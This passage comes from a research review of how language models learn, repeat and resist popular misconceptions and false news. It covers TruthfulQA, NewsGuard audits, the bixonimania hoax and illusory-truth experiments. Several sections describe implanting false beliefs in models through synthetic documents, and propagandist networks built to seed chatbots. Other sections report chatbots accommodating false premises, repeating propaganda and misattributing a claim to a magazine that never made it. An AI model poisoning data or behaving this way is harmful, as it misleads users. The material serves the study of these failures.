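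These results come from one author's work on synthetic mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models. In one exception, the correct solution in the compression test beat a single false rule even though the false rule was the simplest, and the reasons remain unclear. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs agreed with the main finding, as models did not favour the originals over versions with consistent substitutions, such as "Tokyo" for every "Paris".

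Popular misconceptions look more like the consistent false rule than the random errors, since people who are wrong about how much of the brain we use nearly all say ten per cent. In Krestnikov's experiments, when solutions based on the false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, models preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons. At 80 to 20, they preferred it in 90 per cent.

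### What is true and what sounds true

A model's answers to questions about surprising facts can also change during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested published checkpoints, or saved copies, of the base models OLMo3 and Apertus from many points in their training. In one test, they first showed the model obviously true or false statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France", with the correct labels. They then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.

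A model should get these right only if it has learned to track truth rather than what sounds true. Accuracy repeatedly rose and fell during training, even late in pretraining, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues found similar swings in several other tests. The clearest test used arithmetic questions whose example answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by a question whose answer was 8. The larger OLMo3 model scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, zero after 2.19 trillion and 82 per cent after 2.21 trillion. At the low point, it was continuing the pattern of answers instead of doing the arithmetic.

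Wen and colleagues think that simple habits learned early compete with more general ones for limited room in the network, and that the most recent training text affects which the model follows. They have ruled out some other explanations, such as random variation from step to step, since a single training step barely changed the results. But competition for room is still a hypothesis, and a checkpoint that did well on one test often did badly on another.

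The test of surprising facts is also ambiguous. All the labelled examples were obvious, so they fit both "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true". A fall in accuracy could mean that the model adopted the second rule for that prompt, not that it had lost the fact about Mercury. The reader would get a wrong answer in either case.

### How much repetition instils a false claim

Researchers can measure the effect of repetition more directly by training existing models on false text. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained eight models on text that included statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 500 such false statements about each country, two of the smaller models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. After 1,000, all eight models favoured the false capital over the true one at least 95 per cent of the time.

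A model needs more text to learn a more elaborate claim. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote synthetic articles, textbooks and other documents that treated a false claim as fact, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained as an assistant, on these documents mixed with ordinary web text. The model typically began to adopt the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.

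The model adopted false but conceivable claims much more readily than obviously false ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. After training on the gravity claim, it used the wrong law to solve physics problems but could identify the error when asked to criticise a text containing it. For plausible claims, repeating the same texts was enough, since training many times on 2,000 documents worked about as well as training once on 40,000.

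These figures are not thresholds for pretraining, because both teams gave finished models a concentrated dose of one version of a claim, with little or nothing to contradict it. A web corpus contains both the false version and corrections, and the model trains on both while it is still learning everything else.

The same difference may explain a result that seems to conflict with the persona account. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular. Changing the source did not affect what the model learned, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. In the worked example above, style helps the model predict the answer because encyclopaedias and forums give different answers. If every document gives the same answer, distinguishing reliable sources from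 unreliable ones does not improve the model's predictions.

Models can also repeat a false claim without relying on it much. Tian and Rizoiu devised a game in which a program picks a country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's answers to questions such as whether the capital is among four named cities. Models trained on 1,000 false statements per country nearly always favoured the false capital when tested directly. In the game, however, their answers led the program to the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than the answers of models trained on true statements. The program also picked other wrong cities more often, so the false statements had damaged more than the models' knowledge of that one fact.

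The synthetic documents had a deeper effect. After training on the cake claim, Llama used the wrong temperature in recipes and in code for a smart oven, and it defended the claim in a debate with another model. Slocum and colleagues found that paraphrases of one description were enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but varied documents made it much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere. Repeating a single sentence many times may therefore teach a model mostly to recite it, while a claim that appears in many kinds of text, as popular misconceptions usually do, comes closer to belief, in the sense that the model tends to rely on it.

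Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. A model trained on text that included 100 passages from such posts, less than 2 per cent of the total, said in 15 of 36 answers about the fires that people had been arrested for arson. Most of those 15 answers were to questions that did not mention arson. Across the three training runs, the number ranged from 2 to 8 answers out of 12.

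Only seven of the 15 answers gave the inflated figure of 183, and others gave figures such as 13 or 133. A fact-checker who searched only for 183 would have missed the other eight answers. In a follow-up experiment, the model learned the false story from the phrase "arrests for arson" even when the training passages gave the correct count of 24.

### Whether labels and corrections prevent it

In the bushfire experiment, a third set of models, trained on corrected versions of the posts, asserted the arson arrests in only 3 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Correction clearly helped, but these posts replaced the false wording with the police account, which is different from keeping the false claim and labeling it false.

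A label such as "this is false" may be less reliable because a model learns to predict every token in a passage, including those of the false sentence. If the label comes after the claim, the model has already had to predict the claim without it. If the label comes first, the model can learn to predict false claims after such labels, but it must also learn to treat the claim as false when a question includes no label.

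Slocum and colleagues put a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, partly to stop the model from bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations. The model still relied on the claim in relevant conversations that had no tag. This shows that a model can learn a claim from marked text and use it elsewhere, but it does not test labelling, because the tag did not mean "false". When the researchers later told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, its belief in most claims fell only slightly.

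*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes that fact-checked false claims make up 5 to 10 per cent of the text in a later stage of training, each explicitly labelled as false and accompanied by the correct information. Because the label and the correction appear together, success would not show that the label alone was enough. For people, labelling a repeated statement "false" can cancel or reverse the effect of repetition, but we cannot infer from this how a label affects a model's weights.

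Removing the false text later does not undo the training. When Tian and Rizoiu trained affected models further on text that no longer mentioned the countries concerned, the number of false capitals in their answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the correct answers, but in one set of experiments the corrected models did no better than chance in the card game. Models that had never seen the falsehoods scored 88 per cent after the same extra training.

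The models' answers to the yes-or-no questions had become almost uninformative. Those failures were not signs of a hidden belief in the false capitals, since the program picked those capitals on only 25 of 825 boards. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, which is closer to how misinformation appears on the web.

### What post-training changes

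Post-training lets developers favour true answers directly. When they train a model on example answers, the model often still learns to predict text, but people have now chosen that text. In the worked example, this could teach the model to answer every question as an encyclopaedia would, reducing the false answer from 70 per cent to 10. Removing the remaining 10 per cent would require a correction specific to that question, and any error that the encyclopaedias share would also need its own correction.

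Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment suggests that this kind of training can work by selecting among answers the model already contains. Just before the model answered, its internal state held both the true result and the false one, whichever author it was imitating. Post-training might then only need to change which result the model picks. That would explain why Alpaca improved as much with a quarter of the TruthfulQA training questions as with all of them. It would also mean that the false answer remains in the model, and that a different prompt or a little training in the other direction could bring it back. But the model was tiny, and the researchers left the question open for larger ones.

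Some effects of false pretraining text survive post-training. Tian and Rizoiu cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which false claims planted during pretraining persisted through training on example answers and on human preferences. Wen and colleagues gave the same post-training to two checkpoints of one base model. After training on mathematics, one scored 36 per cent on a set of difficult science questions and the other 30 per cent. After general training, one resisted 53 per cent of attempts to make it give harmful answers by writing the start of its answer for it, and the other resisted 21 per cent. These tests don't cover popular misconceptions, but the results suggest that the outcome of post-training depends on what the base model has already learned.

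Post-training can also introduce errors. A rater who believes the ten-per-cent claim may mark down a correct answer, and rewarding answers that people like can teach a model to agree with them. Automatic checks avoid both problems in mathematics and programming, where software can test whether a result is right. Software can't test the claim about the brain this way, so a developer who wants the model to reject it has to rely on people who know the evidence.

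## Do current models repeat widely circulated falsehoods?

In 2021, language models readily repeated popular misconceptions. Current models reject most of the familiar ones when asked about them directly, but they often accept a misconception when a question assumes it. When they can search the web, they also sometimes repeat false stories that first appeared after their training.

### TruthfulQA and the models of 2021

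Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to expose falsehoods that models learn from people, so they chose questions that models would get wrong. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model. A TruthfulQA score therefore does not estimate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

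Lin and colleagues counted an answer as true if it contained no false claims, so "I have no comment" counted as true. They separately judged whether each answer was informative. The table gives the percentages for four sizes of GPT-3, measured in parameters, and for the largest size with a prompt that encouraged caution.

| GPT-3 version | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
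| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| 175 billion, cautious prompt | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

The last row is the best result of any model in the main experiment. The cautious prompt described a professor who avoids common myths and replies "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Most of the improvement came from uninformative answers, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only three percentage points.

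The larger models were generally the least truthful, which surprised many people because larger models did better on most other tests. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that you smash a mirror, while the largest model's was that you get seven years of bad luck. This example suggests that the small models scored well partly because their answers were uninformative. From the smallest to the largest model, the share of answers that were true and informative rose slightly, but the share that were false and informative rose from 58.5 to 79.4 per cent.

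Lin and colleagues had discarded the questions that the largest GPT-3 got right, which could have caused some of this decline. But they found a similar decline in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that they had not used to select questions. Its smallest model gave true answers 44 per cent of the time and its largest 27 per cent.

TruthfulQA also tested versions of its questions with one to three words changed to remove the misconception. GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies originated in China, but it correctly said that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better on the altered questions, so the form of the questions did not cause the errors on the originals. Many of those errors were probably imitative falsehoods, though not always exact copies of the popular version. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model said that people use about 20% of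 their brains, instead of the popular 10%.

The human score of 94 per cent came from one person, who answered 250 randomly chosen questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Lin and colleagues suspect that about a third of this person's errors were disagreements with their answer key. The score shows that someone with a search engine can answer most of the questions correctly. It does not measure how credulous the public is, which would require many people to answer from memory. In their survey, Macdonald and colleagues found that many people accept the ten-per-cent claim about the brain, one of the misconceptions TruthfulQA covers. The comparison was also unequal because the models in the main experiment could not search the web.

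### What a high score means now

Models improved faster than early results suggested. Lin and colleagues extended the trend for a newer model, InstructGPT, in a straight line and found that it would need 10²⁰ parameters to score just 48 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test, though they expected actual progress to be quicker. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the test's creators judged that the strongest model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance, although they had no human score for the new version. Larger base models had also begun to do better than smaller ones. Assistants still did much better than base models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training had made them more truthful.

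The creators had revised the test because the original multiple-choice version offered a shortcut. Each question had one correct answer and usually four or five wrong ones, several of which might be paraphrases of each other. Since only one option could be right, a test-taker could rule out the paraphrases and choose the odd one out. The new version offers one correct and one incorrect answer of similar length. Nearly all the models scored higher on it than on the old one, so they had probably not been relying on the shortcut.

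The new version still allows another shortcut. *Judging by the cover*, published in September 2026, describes a simple classifier that compares the answers only by features such as length, hedging and negation, without using the question. It picks out the true answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One reason is that a quarter of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", but only 6 per cent of the false ones do. The classifier's accuracy is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a public leaderboard, but the figures are not directly comparable because those models had to answer the questions.

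This shows that a model could score well without knowing the facts, but not that any model does. The researchers removed pairs of answers until the classifier did little better than chance, which left 476 of the original 790. Fourteen models ranked in nearly the same order on the reduced set as on the full one. The cues therefore don't explain most of the differences between models, although they may have raised all the scores.

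The test has also been public since 2021, and its creators acknowledge that developers may have used it, or similar questions, to guide post-training. A current model with a high score has learned to reject these misconceptions or ones like them. New questions are needed to test whether it rejects others.

### Models and people on the same misconceptions

A few studies have tested models and people on the same misconceptions, with conflicting results. Koopman and Zuccon found people more gullible than models about popular psychology, and Richter and colleagues found models better than people at identifying myths about the brain. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that people did better than models on autism. On 28 true and false statements, people answered wrongly 36.2 per cent of the time and models 44.8 per cent. People did significantly better on 18 of the statements, far more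 than chance would produce.

The models did better on myths that scientists have often refuted in print, such as the claims that autism is a mental illness or that screen use causes it. One would expect this if models learn corrections from text. *When Machines Get It Wrong* suggests that personal contact may have helped the people, since 19.7 per cent of them had a close relationship with an autistic person. But contact alone can hardly explain the gap, because if everyone else had been wrong as often as the models, those with a close relationship would have had to be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time.

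The choice of statements may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Koopman and Zuccon's list, for example, contained only false statements, which favours a model that tends to answer "false". The subject also matters, and all three studies cover only psychology, the brain or autism. The 44.8 per cent figure is an average over several models, some of which may have done better than the people. The studies don't support a general claim that people believe more myths than models do, or the reverse.

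They also call mainly for verdicts, whereas people often ask for advice that depends on an unstated belief. *MedRedFlag* (2026) examined health questions from real patients that contained false assumptions. GPT-5 addressed the false assumption in 88 per cent of cases but also accommodated it in 73 per cent. If both figures describe the same answers, at least 61 per cent did both. An assistant would do the same if it told the teacher from the first example that the ten-per-cent figure is a myth and then listed exercises for unlocking the other 90 per cent.

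A language model scored the answers and could have favoured those like its own. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge instead, the figures for GPT-5 were 92 and 74 per cent, so the choice of judge made little difference. The harm depends on what the accommodating part of the answer recommends and whether the patient follows it. Patients who only want instructions may skip the correction.

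Models can also reach the right verdict for different reasons from those of human fact-checkers. In a small check on ten false claims from 2025 and 2026, *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) found that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B each called most of the claims incorrect. The match between their reasoning and people's was 65 per cent for GPT-5, 28 per cent for Claude and 12 per cent for Qwen. Ten claims are too few to rank the models, and reasoning that differs from a person's may still be sound. But counting correct verdicts can hide bad reasoning, and a model that rejects one false claim for a bad reason may accept the next.

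### Audits of false news stories

People have had years to correct old misconceptions, but false news stories are often only weeks old. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on such stories. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), NewsGuard asks each chatbot about ten false claims, each in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to spread it might. Each chatbot gives 30 answers, so an audit of ten chatbots collects 300.

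NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated the false claims in 35 per cent of answers in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. The summary in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero over the same year. The table includes these figures and the July 2025 figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The August debunking rates were calculated by subtracting the repetition and non-response rates from 100 per cent.

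| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Falsehoods and debunkings both became more common over the year because chatbots stopped refusing to answer. Among the questions they did answer, the share with false claims rose from 26 per cent (18/69) to 35 per cent, a real increase but much less than a doubling. Whether to include refusals in the comparison depends on what users do after a refusal. They are better off if they then consult a reliable newspaper, but may not be if they turn to social media.

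The results also vary a lot from month to month. Repeated claims and refusals together made up 40 per cent of answers in June 2025, 25 per cent in July and 35 per cent in August. The claims change between audits, and each accounts for a tenth of the answers, so one convincing claim can move the total by up to ten percentage points. Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. The Decoder reports rates of 10 per cent for Claude and 16.67 per cent for Gemini in August 2025, which correspond to three and five answers out of 30.

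NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for January 2026 at more than 28 per cent across 11 chatbots, and NewsGuard again tested 11 chatbots on ten claims in May. The company has a commercial interest in these audits, since it offers the full reports to readers who leave their details and invites them to ask about working with it. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that NewsGuard takes the claims from its own database of provably false claims, which concentrates on controversial subjects and those that people often target with falsehoods. The rates therefore describe how chatbots handle difficult questions, not how often they mislead people in general. A third of the questions also imitate someone who wants to spread the claim. A chatbot that complies has failed to refuse a harmful request, which is different from accepting a falsehood.

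The language of the question also matters. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a NewsGuard audit of chatbots in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, the chatbots repeated the false claim or gave no answer more than half the time. They produced more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. An English-language audit may therefore make the same product look more reliable than it is for people who use it in other languages.

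A more recent test allowed a comparison with ordinary search. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In July 2026, NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, and collected 180 answers. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots corrected the false premise.

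On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunkings because they affirmed the false story in a misleading way, even though they also gave helpful information.

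To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. For a search engine, this meant a first page on which every relevant result repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked the falsehoods most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

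Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links. The first objection limits what the percentages show about everyday use, but not the comparison between products, since all of them received the same questions. A more serious limitation is that NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories. Chatbots may do worse in the first hours after a false story appears, when nobody has examined it and there is less information for them to find.

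### What web search adds

A model without web access has no information about an invented story that first appeared after its training, unless the user mentions it. With web access, it can find the story in seconds, along with any correction. Axios notes that web access made chatbots more useful and accurate for some questions but also led them to amplify misinformation. Search therefore reduces errors from outdated knowledge but introduces errors that depend on what others have recently published.

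*The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested how deceptive evidence affects a model's judgement. GPT-5 gave false claims low ratings when it judged them unaided. After one round of deceptive evidence, its average rating of the easiest claims rose from 1.19 to 2.39, and after three rounds it reached 2.86. For the hardest claims, the average rose from 1.94 to 3.91. The ratings also became more spread out, so the evidence affected some ratings much more than others. A model may therefore reject a falsehood when asked directly and still accept it when a search returns well-written support for it.

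The experiment deliberately supplied misleading evidence, whereas a real search usually returns a mixture of reliable and misleading sources. NPR describes a working paper by the political scientist Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's own test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, but the same pattern would appear if those stories had little reliable coverage, even if Claude weighed each source sensibly.

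Propagandists can exploit this by publishing many copies of a claim. One pro-Russian network, Pravda, seems to have been built for this purpose. According to NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), its designers meant it to influence AI models, and chatbots failed to counter its claims 24 per cent of the time in May 2025. That figure includes cases where the chatbot declined to answer, and it doesn't show that the network caused the failures, because chatbots fail at similar rates on false claims from other sources.

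Search can also help. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that a chatbot had found the only published refutation of a conspiracy theory, an article in Turkish, and summarised it for him in English. Few people searching in English would have found it. Caulfield recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first answer, because the second is usually better.

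The pages cited in an AI answer do not always support it. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the cited pages. Only a small fraction of these claims were fabricated, and the others lacked citations. Google replied that its summaries sometimes combine several pages. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the reader cannot confirm it by following the link.

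### The invented disease bixonimania

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented a disease to see whether chatbots would repeat it. She called it bixonimania and described it as irritation and discoloured skin around the eyes, caused by blue light from screens. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports in *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) that two fake studies of the disease appeared online in April and May 2024, as preprints that no journal had reviewed.

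Thunström made the fraud obvious to any reader. HuffPost's *Η ψεύτικη «ασθένεια» που ξεγέλασε AI και επιστήμονες* lists some of the clues. The supposed author worked at a non-existent university, the acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy from *Star Trek*, and the funding came from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. The text also stated that the whole article was made up and that its fifty participants were imaginary. Thunström chose the disease's name because no doctor would call an eye condition a mania, a psychiatric term.

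Several chatbots nevertheless presented the disease as real. On 13 April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an interesting and relatively rare condition. Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and advised seeing an eye specialist, and ChatGPT assessed whether users' symptoms matched it. Some users asked about bixonimania by name, while others only described their symptoms.

The timing suggests that at least some of these answers came from search. Copilot described the disease in the same month that the first preprint appeared, and developers normally need much longer to train a model on new text and release it. If Copilot did use search, the clues in the preprint may have been available to it when it answered. But a program that retrieves only a summary or a few passages may never process the acknowledgements, which would have stopped a human reader from taking the disease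 seriously.

People repeated the invention too. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* reports that a paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cited the fake research as genuine, and that the journal later retracted the paper. Its authors evidently had not read the preprint carefully, much like the scholars who cited a refutation as support for the myth it refuted. They may have copied the reference from another source, found it in a search or taken it from a chatbot. The reviewers and editors also missed the error before publication.

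The case is poor evidence that machines are more credulous than people, since both treated a document as reliable because it looked like medical research. According to To Vima, Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School says language models are more likely to elaborate on false information when it resembles a medical paper than when it resembles a social media post. Most people probably make a similar distinction, usually with good reason.

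These chatbots are now more than two years old. OpenAI says its current models give safer and more accurate health information, and Google says the answers came from older versions of its models. Asking a current chatbot about bixonimania would not test these claims, because it can find articles that explain the hoax. Researchers would need to invent another disease and repeat the experiment.

### When errors return to the web

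If a user publishes a chatbot's false answer, other people can read it, search tools can retrieve it and developers may include it in later training data. The *Cureus* paper shows how part of this could happen, since it put an invented disease into the medical literature. But a person invented the disease, so the case doesn't show a model's own mistake entering a later model's training data. It's also unclear whether a chatbot contributed to the citation.

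There is better evidence that people use models to produce more of the existing kinds of misleading text. NPR reports that propagandists have used generative AI to publish more articles on at least one pro-Kremlin site. Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment suggests that a small share of misleading text can change a model's answers, but articles scattered through a full training corpus may have much less effect.

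Whether model-written text makes the web less accurate depends on what the models write. Suppose that people's own passages on a subject give the false version of a claim a share *h* of the time, that models write a share *m* of all new passages, and that a share *g* of the models' passages are false. The false share of new text is then

(1 − *m*)*h* + *mg*.

If people are wrong in 60 per cent of their passages and models write 30 per cent of all passages, a model that matches human frequencies leaves the false share at 60 per cent. A model that always gives the most common version, which here is false, raises it to 72 per cent. A model that gives the false version only 10 per cent of the time lowers it to 45 per cent.

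The last case may be closest to what happens with familiar misconceptions, since current models usually reject them when asked directly. Corrections can return to the training data just as errors can. NPR reports that Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once they are in that data. The outlook is worse for claims that nobody has corrected. A model may repeat such a claim to many people, and any who publish it create another apparent source for later searches to find.

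## Does repetition within a conversation make a claim look truer to a model?

When a chatbot searches the web, it may load several pages containing the same false sentence into its context window. A user can also introduce repetition by pasting in a discussion thread where people keep repeating a rumour. Both cases are separate from repetition in the training corpus. People rate a statement as slightly truer if they have met it before. Some language models do too and others don't, and even when a model's results resemble people's, the causes may differ.

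### People and GPT-3 on the same task

Griffin and colleagues wrote about 200 statements and kept 100 that varied in how true, interesting, important and cheerful they seemed. They recruited 1,000 people in the UK and simulated another 1,000 participants with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements, then a second set of 32 that included 16 from the first. A participant might rate a repeated statement for interest the first time and truth the second, or on any other pairing of the four scales, which all ran from 1 to 6.

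GPT-3 retained nothing between prompts, so the second prompt restated the ratings from the first. For example, it might list "Most frogs are green" as a statement the model had earlier rated quite uninteresting. People had to rely on memory, while the model had the statements and its ratings in its context window.

To measure the effect, Griffin and colleagues fitted the equation

*r*′ = *r* + offset + tilt × (*r* − 3.5).

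Here *r* is a statement's average rating from participants who had not seen it before, and *r*′ is its average rating from those who had already rated it on a different scale. The offset is the rise for a statement in the middle of the scale, and the tilt is how much that rise depends on the starting rating. The table gives the offsets with their 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Second rating | People | GPT-3 |
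|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.39) | 0.54 (0.22 to 0.95) |
| Interest | −0.03 (−0.29 to 0.21) | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.04) |
| Sentiment | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.08) | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.20) |
| Importance | −0.11 (−0.27 to 0.08) | 0.00 (−0.17 to 0.20) |

Repetition significantly raised only the truth ratings, both in people and in GPT-3. The rise was about twice as large for GPT-3, but the intervals overlap, so the model may not have been more susceptible than people. Repetition helped doubtful statements most. For each additional point in a statement's starting rating, the rise shrank by 0.15 for people and 0.18 for GPT-3. The equation gives a rise of 0.49 for people and 0.81 for GPT-3 for a statement that started at 2, compared with 0.04 and 0.27 for one that started at 5.

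When both ratings were for truth, repetition had no significant effect on either group. Earlier experiments with people had found the same, but GPT-3's result may have a simpler explanation. Its second prompt contained the truth rating it had already given, so it could have copied the number. Copied ratings would have the same average as first-time ratings, so the offset would be about zero.

GPT-3 and people also disagreed about many of the statements. GPT-3 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the maximum, while people gave it 2.0. The effect of repetition also varied more between statements in GPT-3 than in people. OpenAI has since retired the model, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest as the first evidence that a language model could show this effect.

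### Newer models and a simulated news feed

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four newer models with the same 100 statements. They told each model to act as a Twitter/X user and showed it five feeds of four posts. The model could reshare each post, comment on it or do nothing. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. Within the same context window, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones, based on 336,000 ratings.

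| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

As in Griffin and colleagues' experiment, the extra scales help separate an effect on judged truth from a general effect of familiarity, such as the mere exposure effect, which is people's tendency to prefer things they have seen before. Qwen's ratings rose on every scale, most of all for importance, so its result looks like general familiarity. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly.

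Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. The evidence is weaker than for GPT-3, whose other ratings did not rise significantly. It also depends on how one summarises the data. For statements that Gemma rated as neutral when they were new, the estimated rise at the higher of two randomness settings was 0.87 points for truth and 0.88 for importance. The averages in the table can differ from these figures because repetition raised low ratings more than high ones.

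The experiment also can't show how much the number of repetitions mattered, because the researchers compared statements that appeared five times with statements that had not appeared, and never asked for ratings of the posts that appeared once. A single appearance might have produced most of the effect, as it does in people.

A model's own earlier replies may also have raised its ratings. In a sample conversation that Bouleimen and colleagues reproduce, the repeated statement is that a small number of women see more colours than other people. The model ignored the statement in the first three feeds, reshared it in the last two and then rated it "possibly true". By then the context window contained two of the model's own endorsements, so a high rating might reflect consistency with those replies instead of the repetition.

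The other posts in the feed accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the statement being rated. Repetition and the choice of model and scale together explained about 6 per cent. Each feed ran three times with almost identical results, so the 336,000 ratings amount to far fewer independent observations.

All four models were small, and the researchers dropped three others, mostly for not keeping to the required answer format. The study had no human group, and Griffin and colleagues' human results are not a substitute, because their participants saw each repeated statement only once before, used a different scale and were not playing a role. A model told to act as a social media user may rate statements as such a user would, which may differ from how it would rate them as an ordinary assistant. The results show that the effect depends on the model, but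 not how the largest current models behave.

### Repeated falsehoods against known answers

Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, tested whether repetition can override something a model already answers correctly, which truth ratings of obscure statements don't show. They used models that are now old. For each model, they chose trivia questions it had answered correctly, then placed a false statement before the question one, two, five or ten times. For example, they stated that Alfred Hitchcock directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* before asking who directed the film. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

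| Model | No false statement | Once | Twice | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 92.1 | 75.9 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2 | 78.1 | 64.2 | 59.2 | 57.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 51.6 | 35.2 | 28.7 | 26.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 82.9 | 35.9 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 15.8 |

Every model did worse with repetition, and the first two copies caused most of the decline. GPT-4o lost 30 percentage points and GPT-3.5 lost 40. Bouleimen and colleagues describe these two models as resilient, but they were resilient only compared with the smaller models. The models also gave their wrong answers higher probabilities as the number of copies grew, so a wrong answer could look more certain after ten copies than after one.

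The models may have made these errors without treating the statements as true, because a short passage followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, where the right response is to answer from the passage. Fastowski and Kasneci also tried a prompt that asked for the true answer. With ten copies of the false statement, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 69 to 81 per cent. The ambiguity of the task seems to explain part of GPT-4o's decline, but the new prompt hardly helped LLaMA-2.

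### Copies and independent sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether models distinguish between having more sources and having more text. They gave 13 openly available models two conflicting tables of facts about an invented person, place or product and asked which value was correct. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media account, the models generally favoured the agency's value.

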